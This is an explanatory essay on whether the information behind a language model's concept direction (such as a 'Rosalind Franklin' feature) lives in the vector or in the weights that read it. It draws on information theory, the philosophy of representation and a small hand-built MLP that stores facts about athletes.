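# Where the information in a concept direction resides: the vector or the weights that read it

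## Directions, coefficients and the weights that read them

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks. In language models, much of their work is on vectors, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They have often found that one direction in the space of those vectors corresponds to one concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported millions of such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. Some corresponded to famous people, such as Abraham Lincoln, Albert Einstein, Margaret Thatcher, Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin. The Franklin direction was active on passages about her X-ray images, Watson and Crick, and the Nobel Prize she did not receive.

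At any given point in a text, the model's activation along this direction is a single number, which can be zero, small or large. That number alone can't encode the facts that Rosalind Franklin was a chemist, that she worked in London and that she died in 1958. Language models can answer questions about such facts, so they must get the information from something other than this number.

### Inside one pass through the model

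A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it holds a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as little more than an encoding of the token. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and is just the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at one layer and position, on one input, is called an activation vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

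Layers take information out of the stream with the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product of (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. When one of the two vectors has length 1, as (0.6, 0.8) does, the dot product is how far the other extends in that direction, and it is zero if the two are perpendicular. "Reading" means little more than taking the dot product of a component's fixed list of weights with the activation vector to get a number.

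The simplest reader is a neuron in an MLP layer, the part of each transformer layer that treats every position separately. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, define such a neuron as a pair of vectors. One of them, the reading weights, detects a pattern in the stream. The other, the writing weights, is what the neuron adds to the stream in response. Between the two stands a single number:

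activation = f(reading weights · activation vector + bias)

output = activation × writing weights

The bias is a learned constant and f is a nonlinear function. In the simplest version, f turns every negative number into zero, so the neuron adds nothing until the vector matches the reading weights well enough. Many current models use more elaborate versions. The vector a neuron writes doesn't have to resemble the one it reads. For example, a neuron can respond to a name and add a vector for a profession, which is why some researchers describe these layers as key-value storage. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

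Attention heads also read the stream and move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by one weight matrix, and the vectors at all positions up to and including it by another. The dot products of the results determine how much the head draws from each position. Other matrices determine what it takes from those positions and what it adds at the current one. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so it picks up only part of what a vector contains.

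### One vector, many directions

"The model's representation of Rosalind Franklin" can mean a concept direction, its coefficient, or an activation vector. The concept direction is a vector of length 1 that is the same for every input once training has ended. Its coefficient is a number that measures how strongly the direction is present at one position of one input. The activation vector is the full list of thousands of numbers at that position, and it represents many concepts at once.

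The statement that the Franklin vector contains her nationality could refer to an activation vector, a coefficient or a direction. It is a sensible hypothesis about the activation vector at the end of her name, since earlier layers may already have added a component for "British" there. It is untenable as a claim about the coefficient. Most of the disagreement is over what it means as a claim about the direction, which is hard to say.

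Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as a sum in which each direction *d* appears multiplied by its coefficient *c*:

activation vector = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

In real models, the sum only approximates the vector. Templeton and colleagues needed fewer than 300 nonzero terms per token on average, out of as many as 34 million available directions, and their sums explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the vectors. The unexplained variance, up to 35 percent, is not necessarily noise.

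The size of a coefficient is also easy to misread. For a property that comes in degrees, such as redness, the coefficient may track the degree. Being Einstein doesn't come in degrees, so Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, interpret the coefficient for a person or place as strength of representation, meaning how much the input gives evidence for that entity or makes it salient. A larger coefficient for Franklin therefore doesn't carry more information about him.

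A stream of 4,000 dimensions can hold at most 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions. Models seem to use many more directions than that, with slight overlaps between them, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced it by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network represented only the two most important. When each was rarely active, the network represented extra features in overlapping directions, with some interference between them.

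The arithmetic in that toy example scales. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at a time, the number of dimensions needed to store them and read them by dot products grows no faster than *k*² log *m*. For a fixed *k*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. How many directions a real model has room for is much less certain. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated this for dozens of open models and found that the estimate depends exponentially on how much overlap between directions is tolerated.

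Overlap also means that the best weights for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8). A text with coefficient 2 for cat and 3 for happy produces the vector (3.8, 2.4). A neuron whose reading weights equal the cat direction gets 3.8 instead of 2, because the happy feature adds 1.8. Reading weights of (1, −0.75) get exactly 2, since they are perpendicular to the happy direction. Accurate reading requires each feature's reading weights to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions, but those directions may overlap one another considerably. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) also separates encoding from decoding directions, in image networks, and places the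 information about whether a concept is present in one signal value per input.

### How researchers find and name directions

The most direct way to find a concept direction is to take a difference of means. Researchers sort inputs into two classes, average each class's activation vectors at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds a direction for "valid argument" this way, sorting the examples by the model's own verdicts. Researchers can also fit a probe, a small classifier, to activation vectors. Its weights form a direction too, though strictly one for reading a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the vectors, but not that the model uses it.

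Sparse autoencoders, which Templeton and colleagues used, find directions without sorted examples. An autoencoder is a separate network with two layers. The first turns an activation vector into a very long list of coefficients, and the second rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions with those coefficients. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead derives directions from the model's output. Its "Jacobian lens" measures how a tiny change to the residual stream shifts the model's score for a given word, now or later in the text. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives the word's direction.

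No method produces a description along with the direction. The Franklin direction was feature number 1,834,043 of about four million in the autoencoder. To find out what a feature represented, Templeton and colleagues looked at the passages that activated it most. For a few selected features, they also had another model grade how well the passages fitted the proposed label, and they forced the activation up or down to see whether the output changed to match. With the Jacobian lens, the label is the word that the direction makes the model more likely to produce. With a difference of means, the label comes from whoever sorted the examples.

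A direction is named for the inputs that activate it or the outputs it causes, and the model's weights connect it to both. A name like "Rosalind Franklin" reminds human readers of what they have heard about her, so they can easily come to think that the direction itself contains a description of her.

The names given to directions can also mislead in simpler ways. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to labeling features by their strongest examples, because most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Failing to find a direction for a concept is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found directions for only about 60 percent of them. They suspect that larger autoencoders would find more, and note that a model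 can also represent a specific thing by combining several general features.

A concept direction is fixed only within one layer of one model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers in which the concept takes shape. The average cosine was 0.285, where 1 would mean no change and 0 a right angle. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computed, for each context separately, the direction that most promotes a concept's words. In most of its models, the directions for one concept in different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. Which direction is most effective depends on all the later layers, so this result is compatible with a stable direction that represents the concept. But it does count against using one vector as "the concept" for every purpose.

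### A key, a content, or a badly posed question

One view is that the direction works as a key, which only selects facts stored in the weights. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, gives the standard example. At the token "Jordan", the model combines "the current token is Jordan" with "the previous token is Michael". This combination acts as a key into something like a database in the MLP layers, which add "basketball", "Chicago" and other associations to the residual stream before anything in the text requires them.

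If that is right, a direction should be useless where the right components can no longer read it. *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test. One model read private descriptions of objects and sent a second model only the index numbers of words. The second model looked up its own direction for each word, added it to its activations at reserved positions, and answered questions. Nine receiving models that added the directions a fifth of the way through their layers answered all four questions about a scene correctly in 72 to 98 percent of cases. Assigning words the directions of other words reduced this to at most 4.4 percent. In four models used for development, adding directions about two thirds of the way through the layers or later failed at any strength, because later tokens have to retrieve the facts through attention in lower layers, which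 a late addition doesn't affect.

Even if a direction depends on the weights that read it, it may do more than help the model look up information stored in those weights. In one variant, the message named only a landmark, such as Meteora, and the question was which object was in Greece. Success ranged from 24 to 64 percent. The receiving model must have supplied the link to Greece. It may have looked up the link after the direction was inserted, or the direction, which the researchers took from activations a fifth of the way up the layers, may already have contained a component for Greece.

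The opposing view is that the direction itself carries content, and the best evidence for this is geometric. Near the Golden Gate Bridge direction, Templeton and colleagues found directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and tourist sights in other countries were further still. Randomly assigned labels would show no such pattern. Because neighbouring directions overlap, weights that read one also respond somewhat to the next, so some of a direction's meaning is available to any weights that read it. The review of the workspace paper describes facts as a lookup, but it also makes a functional argument for this view. Many circuits produce a concept like "basketball" and many others use it, and they can only work together if they share one consistent direction, much as programs share a fixed interface. The angles between directions can place the bridge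 near San Francisco, but it is hard to see how they would give the year it opened.

Others would reject the choice between the vector and the weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the numbers in every direction would change but the model would behave exactly as before. Beckmann and Queloz say that a direction has its interpretation because of how training shaped the model's parameters. On this view, the information depends on how the vector and the weights relate, so it cannot be located in either one alone.

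The rotation argument shows that a direction has no meaning apart from the weights that read it. A rotation changes vectors and weights together and preserves the relation between them. An experimenter can instead change the weights and keep the vector, or give the same weights a different vector, and see which facts change.

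## What "information in a vector" can mean

"Information" has several exact meanings that give different answers for the same vector, so what such experiments show about where a fact is depends on the meaning.

### Which message arrived

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which founded information theory, is about getting messages from one place to another. For Shannon, this problem depends only on which message the sender picks from the set of possible ones, not on what the message means. An unlikely message rules out more alternatives, so it carries more information. A message with probability *p* has a surprisal of log₂(1/*p*) bits, and entropy is the average surprisal over the messages.

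Suppose the Rosalind Franklin direction is active on one token in 10,000. When it is active, the surprisal is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. When it is inactive, the surprisal is only about 0.00014 bits, because that is what almost always happens. The entropy is

0.0001 × 13.3 + 0.9999 × 0.00014 ≈ 0.0015 bits per token

The size of the coefficient adds some information about strength. In principle one number could encode any amount of information, but noise and limited precision leave few values that a later component could tell apart. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, allow 7 bits for each nonzero coefficient. Their example is a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 directions, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Each active direction takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 to record its strength, so the whole list takes about 1,405 bits.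 Sending all 768 numbers of the activation vector at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A whole vector can therefore hold much more information than any one coefficient, and researchers have encoded a text of 1,568 tokens in a single vector.

On these figures, the Franklin coefficient carries about 20 bits when it is active, which is enough to pick one message out of a million if the receiver already has the million messages.

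Entropy also doesn't depend on what a signal is about. Warren Weaver, who wrote an introduction to Shannon's theory, warned against confusing information with meaning, since a meaningful message and a piece of nonsense can contain equal information. A neuron that was active on a random one in 10,000 tokens would have the same entropy as the Franklin direction. They differ in mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The Franklin coefficient has mutual information with the topic of the text, while the random neuron has none.

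*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an object that isn't random contains no Shannon information. A concept direction is the same for every input, so it carries no Shannon information about the input. The year of Franklin's death doesn't vary from text to text, so the direction carries no Shannon information about that either. One could introduce randomness by imagining many training runs on different data and asking what the resulting directions reveal about the data. But that is a question about what training stored, and it can also be asked about a single model.

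### How much is left to write

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Its conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it when given something else as input. Both apply to a single fixed object, such as one biography, so they allow a direct comparison:

K(biography), K(biography | direction), K(biography | direction and weights)

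If the direction contains the biography, the second number should be much smaller than the first. If the direction is only a key, the second should be almost as large as the first, and only the third should be small.

No algorithm can compute these lengths exactly, but *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from the probabilities that a model gives to a text. Suppose a program has to output the year Franklin died and has narrowed it down to 128 equally likely years. It needs another 7 bits to specify 1958. If the program can run a language model that gives 1958 a probability of 90 percent, it needs only about 0.15 bits, because the model's weights supply the rest.

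Any good model of English can compress English text, so only part of the saving on a biography comes from facts about its subject. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a model with a reference model to separate what it has memorized about particular data from what it has learned in general. For Franklin, the ideal reference model would have learned English and chemistry from text that never mentioned her.

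On the key view, a concept direction is like a code word in a codebook that sender and receiver both own. The same short word can stand for a page of any length. Templeton and colleagues found the Franklin direction among about four million others, so anyone who has the model and their autoencoder can specify it with 22 bits. The rest of the information in Franklin's biography has to come from the model and autoencoder.

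The weights have plenty of room for this information. To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with between about 80,000 and 7 million parameters, on random strings, which can only be memorized. Memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83, so capacity depends on much more than disk space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with synthetic facts. Even at that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store 250 megabytes.

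### What a limited reader can extract

At the token "Jordan", as the previous section described, the MLP layers of a model add "basketball" to a vector that previously represented little more than the name. It looks as though they have put new information into the stream. But a theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to forbid this. If *t* is any fixed function, then

I(*t*(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

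where I is mutual information. In words, computing something from X can't increase what X reveals about Y. A trained layer is a fixed function of the vectors it receives. Attention can bring information to one position from another, but the vectors at all positions taken together can't gain any information about the input.

Under fairly general conditions, the amount of information about the prompt, by Shannon's measure, stays constant from layer to layer in a language model. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. Exceptions require parameter values that random initialization followed by gradient descent has zero probability of reaching. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.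 Given the vectors at every position, their algorithm recovers the exact text by trying candidate tokens one position at a time.

The paradox comes from assuming an unlimited reader. Mutual information measures what such a reader could find out. A reader without limits could have a table of every athlete's sport, so for that reader the name "Michael Jordan" already contains the information "basketball".

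Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with a specified class of readers, V. They define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average surprisal that any reader in V can achieve when predicting Y from X. The usable information that X gives about Y is the improvement over predicting Y without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

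If V contains every possible reader, this is the same as Shannon's mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can increase it.

A vector can contain information that a class of readers cannot use. In an invented example with four equally likely athletes, Anna Berg and Ivan Holt play basketball, while Anna Holt and Ivan Berg play tennis. A vector represents each name with two numbers. The first is +1 for Anna or −1 for Ivan, and the second is +1 for Berg or −1 for Holt. The name determines the sport, so the vector has 1 bit of Shannon information about it. But the usable information is zero for the class of readers that can only compute one dot product, add a constant and turn the result into a probability. Half the Annas play basketball and so do half the Bergs, and no weighting of the two numbers predicts the sport better than giving each sport a probability of one half.

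Now we add a layer of two neurons that have reading weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and turn negative numbers into zero. The first neuron has an activation of 2 for Anna Berg, and the second has an activation of 2 for Ivan Holt. Neither is active for the tennis players. If both neurons write to a third entry of the vector, that entry is 2 for basketball and 0 for tennis. The Shannon information is still 1 bit, but now a simple reader can extract almost all of it. If the reading weights had been (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the layer would have marked the two tennis players as basketball players instead, given the same vectors.

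Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code, but a human reader can only use the decrypted text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly notes that a model's last-layer vectors uniquely determine its input, and that the difficulty is in computing the input from them.

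So facts can "appear" in later layers without violating any theorem. The layer makes them usable by readers that don't already have them. In this sense, it is reasonable to say that an activation vector contains "basketball" after the lookup but not before. A claim about what a vector contains is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the readers. For example, a verbalizer may recognize Franklin from a vector and supply her biography from its own weights.

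Usable information doesn't distinguish between facts and calculations, however. A layer that computes 2¹⁰⁰ and a layer that retrieves the year Rosalind Franklin died both make an answer easier to read. Description length does distinguish them, because a short program can compute 2¹⁰⁰ from the question. Nobody can derive 1958 from her name, so the year has to be stored somewhere.

### What a direction is for

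Philosophers ask instead why one thing represents another at all. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, borrows their distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the part of a network that represents something, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a chemist. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both.

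In Ruth Millikan's theory, every representation stands between a producer and one or more consumers, all designed by evolution or learning to work together (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). For example, when a beaver splashes its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Nothing about the splash describes a predator, but it means there is danger at that place and time, because diving helps the beavers only if there is danger.

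The Franklin direction also has producers, the earlier components that write it, and consumers, the later ones that read it. Training adjusted both so that the model would predict text better. On an account like Millikan's, the direction represents Franklin because the later components use it in ways that improve predictions when the text really is about her. Like the splash, the direction doesn't need to contain a description of what it represents.

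Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give to the consumers. Millikan rejects the label "consumer theory", though many readers have used it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nicholas Shea argues that use is not enough, and that a simple representation must also carry correlational information, which roughly means that its presence makes what it represents more likely. Millikan replied that this kind of information isn't needed to explain why true representations lead to successful behaviour. Karen Neander gives priority to the producer, and so to what causes a representation when everything works as it should, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

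Interpretability researchers face a version of this choice when they label a direction, either by the passages that activate it or by the words it promotes. If a direction were active only on passages about Franklin, but later layers used it only to predict words about overlooked scientists, the two methods would label it differently.

These theories are about what a direction represents and don't settle how many facts go with it. If every use of a direction by a later component counted towards the direction's content, the Franklin direction would change its meaning each time training added a fact about her. Two models would then rarely represent the same person. If only some uses count, a theory has to specify which, and philosophers have found that difficult.

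Connectionists, who model thinking with networks of simple units, made a more specific claim about where the facts are. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton described a network that stores facts about 27 members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each man has one unit, connected to units for his name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation. Activating the name "Lance" activates Lance's unit, which activates the units for his properties. McClelland and his coauthors point out that Lance's unit contains no copy of his description. The network stores only the strengths of the connections, which allow it to recreate the description when something activates the unit.

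In one simulation, McClelland and colleagues left out the information that Lance was a burglar, but the network filled it in anyway. Lance's other properties partly activated the units of several similar men, all burglars, and these activated the "burglar" unit. None of Lance's own connections stored that answer, and the network would have given it even if it had been false. A key can therefore retrieve guesses based on other entries.

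The same chapter describes a network that has no separate unit for each object. Four numbers represent the sight of a rose, and sixteen connections turn them into four numbers that represent its smell. If one of the first four numbers is missing, the network still produces the right smell pattern, but more weakly. An input pattern can therefore act as a key without being arbitrary, because similar inputs retrieve similar outputs.

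### Could the orientation encode a description?

A unit in the gang network has only its activation and its connections, whereas a concept direction is also a list of numbers. In a stream with 4,000 dimensions, the list has 4,000 numbers, which could store about 14,400 bits at 3.6 bits each. English text compresses to roughly one bit per character, so this is enough for a biography of more than 2,000 words. Even if a coefficient is too small to hold a biography, the orientation of the direction could still hold one.

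The orientation of the Franklin direction is the same whether the text is about Franklin or soup. The input can change only the coefficient. If a single neuron writes the direction, the orientation is that neuron's output weights, scaled to length 1. If many components write it, the orientation is a mixture of their output weights. Any biographical information in the orientation would therefore already be in the weights.

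Nor can later components inspect the 4,000 numbers as a person would inspect a page. Apart from a step that rescales the whole vector, the direction *d* with coefficient *c* affects a component with reading weights *r* only by adding

*c* × (*r* · *d*)

to its dot product. Suppose someone did spell out the biography in *d*, with one character code per entry. Rotating the stream and all the matrices connected to it would scramble the codes, and the model would still give the same answers. Whatever it was using must have been in the dot products, which the rotation preserves.

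Even given this reply, a weaker version of the objection may well be true. Suppose the Franklin direction consists of 0.8 of a direction of its own, 0.48 of the "chemist" attribute direction and 0.36 of the "British" one, all perpendicular to each other. (The squares add up to 1 because the vector has length 1.) A component that reads "chemist" then receives 0.48 times the Franklin coefficient. It needs no weights specific to Franklin, and it works equally well for Marie Curie. In this case, it is fair to say that the Franklin direction encodes Franklin's profession.

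A whole biography would be harder to fit in this way. If a direction of length 1 combined a hundred perpendicular attributes equally, each would have a component of only 0.1. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. If 300 other directions were active at the same strength, their overlaps with one attribute would typically add up to about 0.27, which would obscure a signal of 0.1. This is only a rough guide, because better reading weights could filter out some of the interference and real directions aren't random. It suggests that the orientation has room for the main facts about a person and much less room for the rest.

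A nonzero dot product doesn't show that the model uses a fact. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describe "interference weights", connections between features that arise because many features share one stream. These connections are useless to the model or even harmful. Finding out whether an overlap between "Franklin" and "chemist" matters requires removing it and checking whether the model's answers change.

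The orientation of a concept direction itself consists of weights, so "vector or weights" is the wrong choice for it. The open question is which weights hold a given fact. If the Franklin direction has a "chemist" component, the fact is in the weights that write the direction, and any part of the model that reads "chemist" can use it immediately. Otherwise, the fact is in later weights that respond to Franklin and write "chemist". Adding the direction to the residual stream after those later weights would make "chemist" readable in the first case but not in the second. The choice between vector and weights still makes sense for an activation vector, because its contents depend on the input and on how many layers have already processed it.

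## A small network built by hand to store facts

Finding out which weights hold a fact in a trained model takes many experiments, but in a small network built by hand, the builder chooses those weights. The network in this section has a residual stream of six dimensions and an MLP layer of two neurons, and it stores the sports and birthplaces of two athletes. One of its facts, that Michael Jordan plays basketball, is a popular example, which 3Blue1Brown's online lesson series *Neural Networks* uses to show how an MLP layer could store a fact.

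Each axis of the stream stands for one thing. In order, they are Michael Jordan, Babe Ruth, basketball, baseball, Brooklyn (Jordan's birthplace) and Baltimore (Ruth's). The two neurons have these weights:

| Neuron | Reading weights | Bias | Writing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 2) |

Between reading and writing, each neuron applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With a bias of −0.5, a neuron therefore outputs zero unless its dot product exceeds 0.5.

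Suppose earlier layers have recognized Jordan's name, so that the stream is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The Jordan direction has coefficient 1 and everything else is zero. The layer then computes

neuron 1: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

neuron 2: 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which becomes 0

output: 0.5 × (0, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0) = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0)

and adds the output to the stream, which becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The stream now represents Jordan, basketball and Brooklyn.

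If the coefficient is 2 instead of 1, neuron 1 has an activation of 1.5 and the stream becomes (2, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0). Basketball and Brooklyn are three times as strong as before, but they are still the only two facts the layer outputs, and no coefficient will make it output Jordan's height.

### Changing one thing at a time

If we swap the writing weights of the two neurons and change nothing else, the same Jordan vector, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), still activates the same neuron by the same amount, but the stream becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The stream now represents Jordan as a baseball player from Baltimore.

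Adding a fact is just as easy. Jordan did play a season of minor-league baseball, in 1994. We can store this in the original network by changing the fourth of neuron 1's writing weights from 0 to 2. The Jordan vector now produces (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0), which includes both sports. The edit adds a fact about Jordan without changing the Jordan direction.

The rotation argument from earlier sections can also be worked through in numbers. Take the axes in pairs (the two athletes, the two sports and the two cities) and turn each pair by about 53 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) becomes (−0.8, 0.6). Do this to every vector and to all reading and writing weights. The Jordan vector is now (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so are neuron 1's reading weights. Their dot product is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so neuron 1 again has an activation of 0.5. Its writing weights have become (0, 0, 1.2, 1.6,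 1.2, 1.6), and the stream ends up as

(0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8)

All six of these numbers have changed. But a later component that reads basketball now has the reading weights (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), so it still gets 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as in the original network. The same happens with any rotation, because rotations preserve lengths and angles, and therefore dot products.

If only the Jordan vector turns and the weights stay the same, the layer mostly retrieves the wrong facts. Neuron 1 gets 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and neuron 2 gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the layer adds (0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6), which is mostly baseball and Baltimore. After a quarter turn, the vector would retrieve only Ruth's facts.

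### Rotating a real model

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a language model with 200 million parameters. They generated a random rotation and applied it to every matrix that reads from the residual stream, and applied its inverse to every matrix that writes to it. The model's predictions got slightly worse on average, by much less than the usual difference between two models trained from different random starting points. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that a whole transformer block, including attention, produces a rotated version of its original output if it receives rotated vectors and its weights are rotated to match.

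Normalization layers complicate this, because most models rescale the whole vector before a component reads the stream. RMSNorm divides the vector by a number that depends only on its length, which a rotation doesn't change. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries from each entry, and that average depends on the axes. In the six-dimensional network, LayerNorm would turn the final stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), and a component that reads Jordan would get 1. It would turn the rotated stream into (−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1), and the rotated component would get −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, so the two networks would no longer behave the same.

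*SliceGPT* (2024) shows how to get around this by converting a model with LayerNorm into an equivalent one with RMSNorm, moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. RMSNorm often has a learned scale for each entry, which also depends on the axes, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next matrix can absorb it. So the argument applies to real models, though some must be rewritten first.

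Trained models do treat some axes specially. In the model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 entries in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect that this is caused by the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training, because it scales the adjustment for each weight separately. They also trained a version in which every component read and wrote through its own random rotation. It performed as well as the ordinary model, so the special axes aren't necessary for that performance.

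### Where the facts are after the layer

The weights in the hand-built network store the facts, and the Jordan direction only determines which of them the layer retrieves. Even that depends partly on the weights, since the Jordan vector selects neuron 1 only because neuron 1's reading weights point the same way.

After the layer has run, however, the facts are in the activation vector, in the sense that simple readers can use them. A later component can read basketball from (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) without having any weights for Jordan. If someone then deleted both neurons, the rest of the network would still have what it needs to finish the sentence.

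The example can't show where trained models keep such facts, because its builder chose to put them in the MLP layer. The builder could instead have given the Jordan direction basketball and Brooklyn components, like the "chemist" component of the Franklin direction in the previous section, and that would have made the two neurons unnecessary.

### Neurons as keys and values

The idea that real MLP layers work like this one goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They called a neuron's reading weights its key and its writing weights its value. Leaving out biases, they wrote the layer as

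FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · Kᵀ) · V

where each row of K is a key and each row of V is a value. This is almost the formula for an older design called a neural memory, which compares an input with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the values. The main difference is that a neural memory adjusts the proportions of the mixture so that they add up to 1.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues randomly picked 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each one, they collected the 25 pieces of text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

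The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's writing weights into scores for possible next words, then checked whether the top-scoring word matched the word that followed the text that most activated the neuron. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers. The match rate rose to 3.5 percent in the later layers, which is thousands of times better than chance but still low. This is possibly because early layers write vectors for other layers to use, and those vectors don't translate directly into words.

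Trained neurons are also messier than the two in the example. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and a typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top word for a layer as a whole was not the top word for any single neuron in it. These findings support the view that MLP layers match patterns and write something in response, but not the view that each fact has its own neuron.

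Researchers still use the key-value reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the neurons' own vectors are almost as easy to interpret as directions from sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of additional training to find.

### Fitting more facts into the same weights

Using one neuron per person would be wasteful. With a 4,000-dimensional stream, each neuron has 8,000 weights, but picking a birthplace out of a thousand cities takes only about ten bits. To see how much better a layer can do, researchers have designed layers that store as many facts as possible.

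Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) treats a set of facts as a mapping from key vectors to value vectors, such as from countries to their capitals. A layer stores the set if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any of the others. The output for France must have a larger dot product with the vector for Paris than with those for Rome or Lima, but it doesn't have to equal the vector for Paris.

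This definition implies a minimum number of weights. If there are *F* keys and *F* possible values, specifying one value takes log₂ *F* bits, so storing all *F* facts takes *F* log₂ *F* bits, or about 20 million bits for a million facts. If each weight can hold only a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to *F* log *F*.

A very simple way to store facts is to add them all up in one matrix. For each fact, multiply the value vector by the key vector to get a matrix, and take the sum of these matrices. This is called a Hebbian memory. When a key comes in, the output is a sum of all the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its own key with the incoming one. Suppose Jordan's key is (1, 0), Ruth's is (0.6, 0.8), and the values are perpendicular vectors of length 1 for basketball and baseball. The output for Jordan is then

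1 × basketball + 0.6 × baseball

Basketball wins by a margin of 0.4. The 0.6 is cross-talk, which gets worse as more facts go into the matrix.

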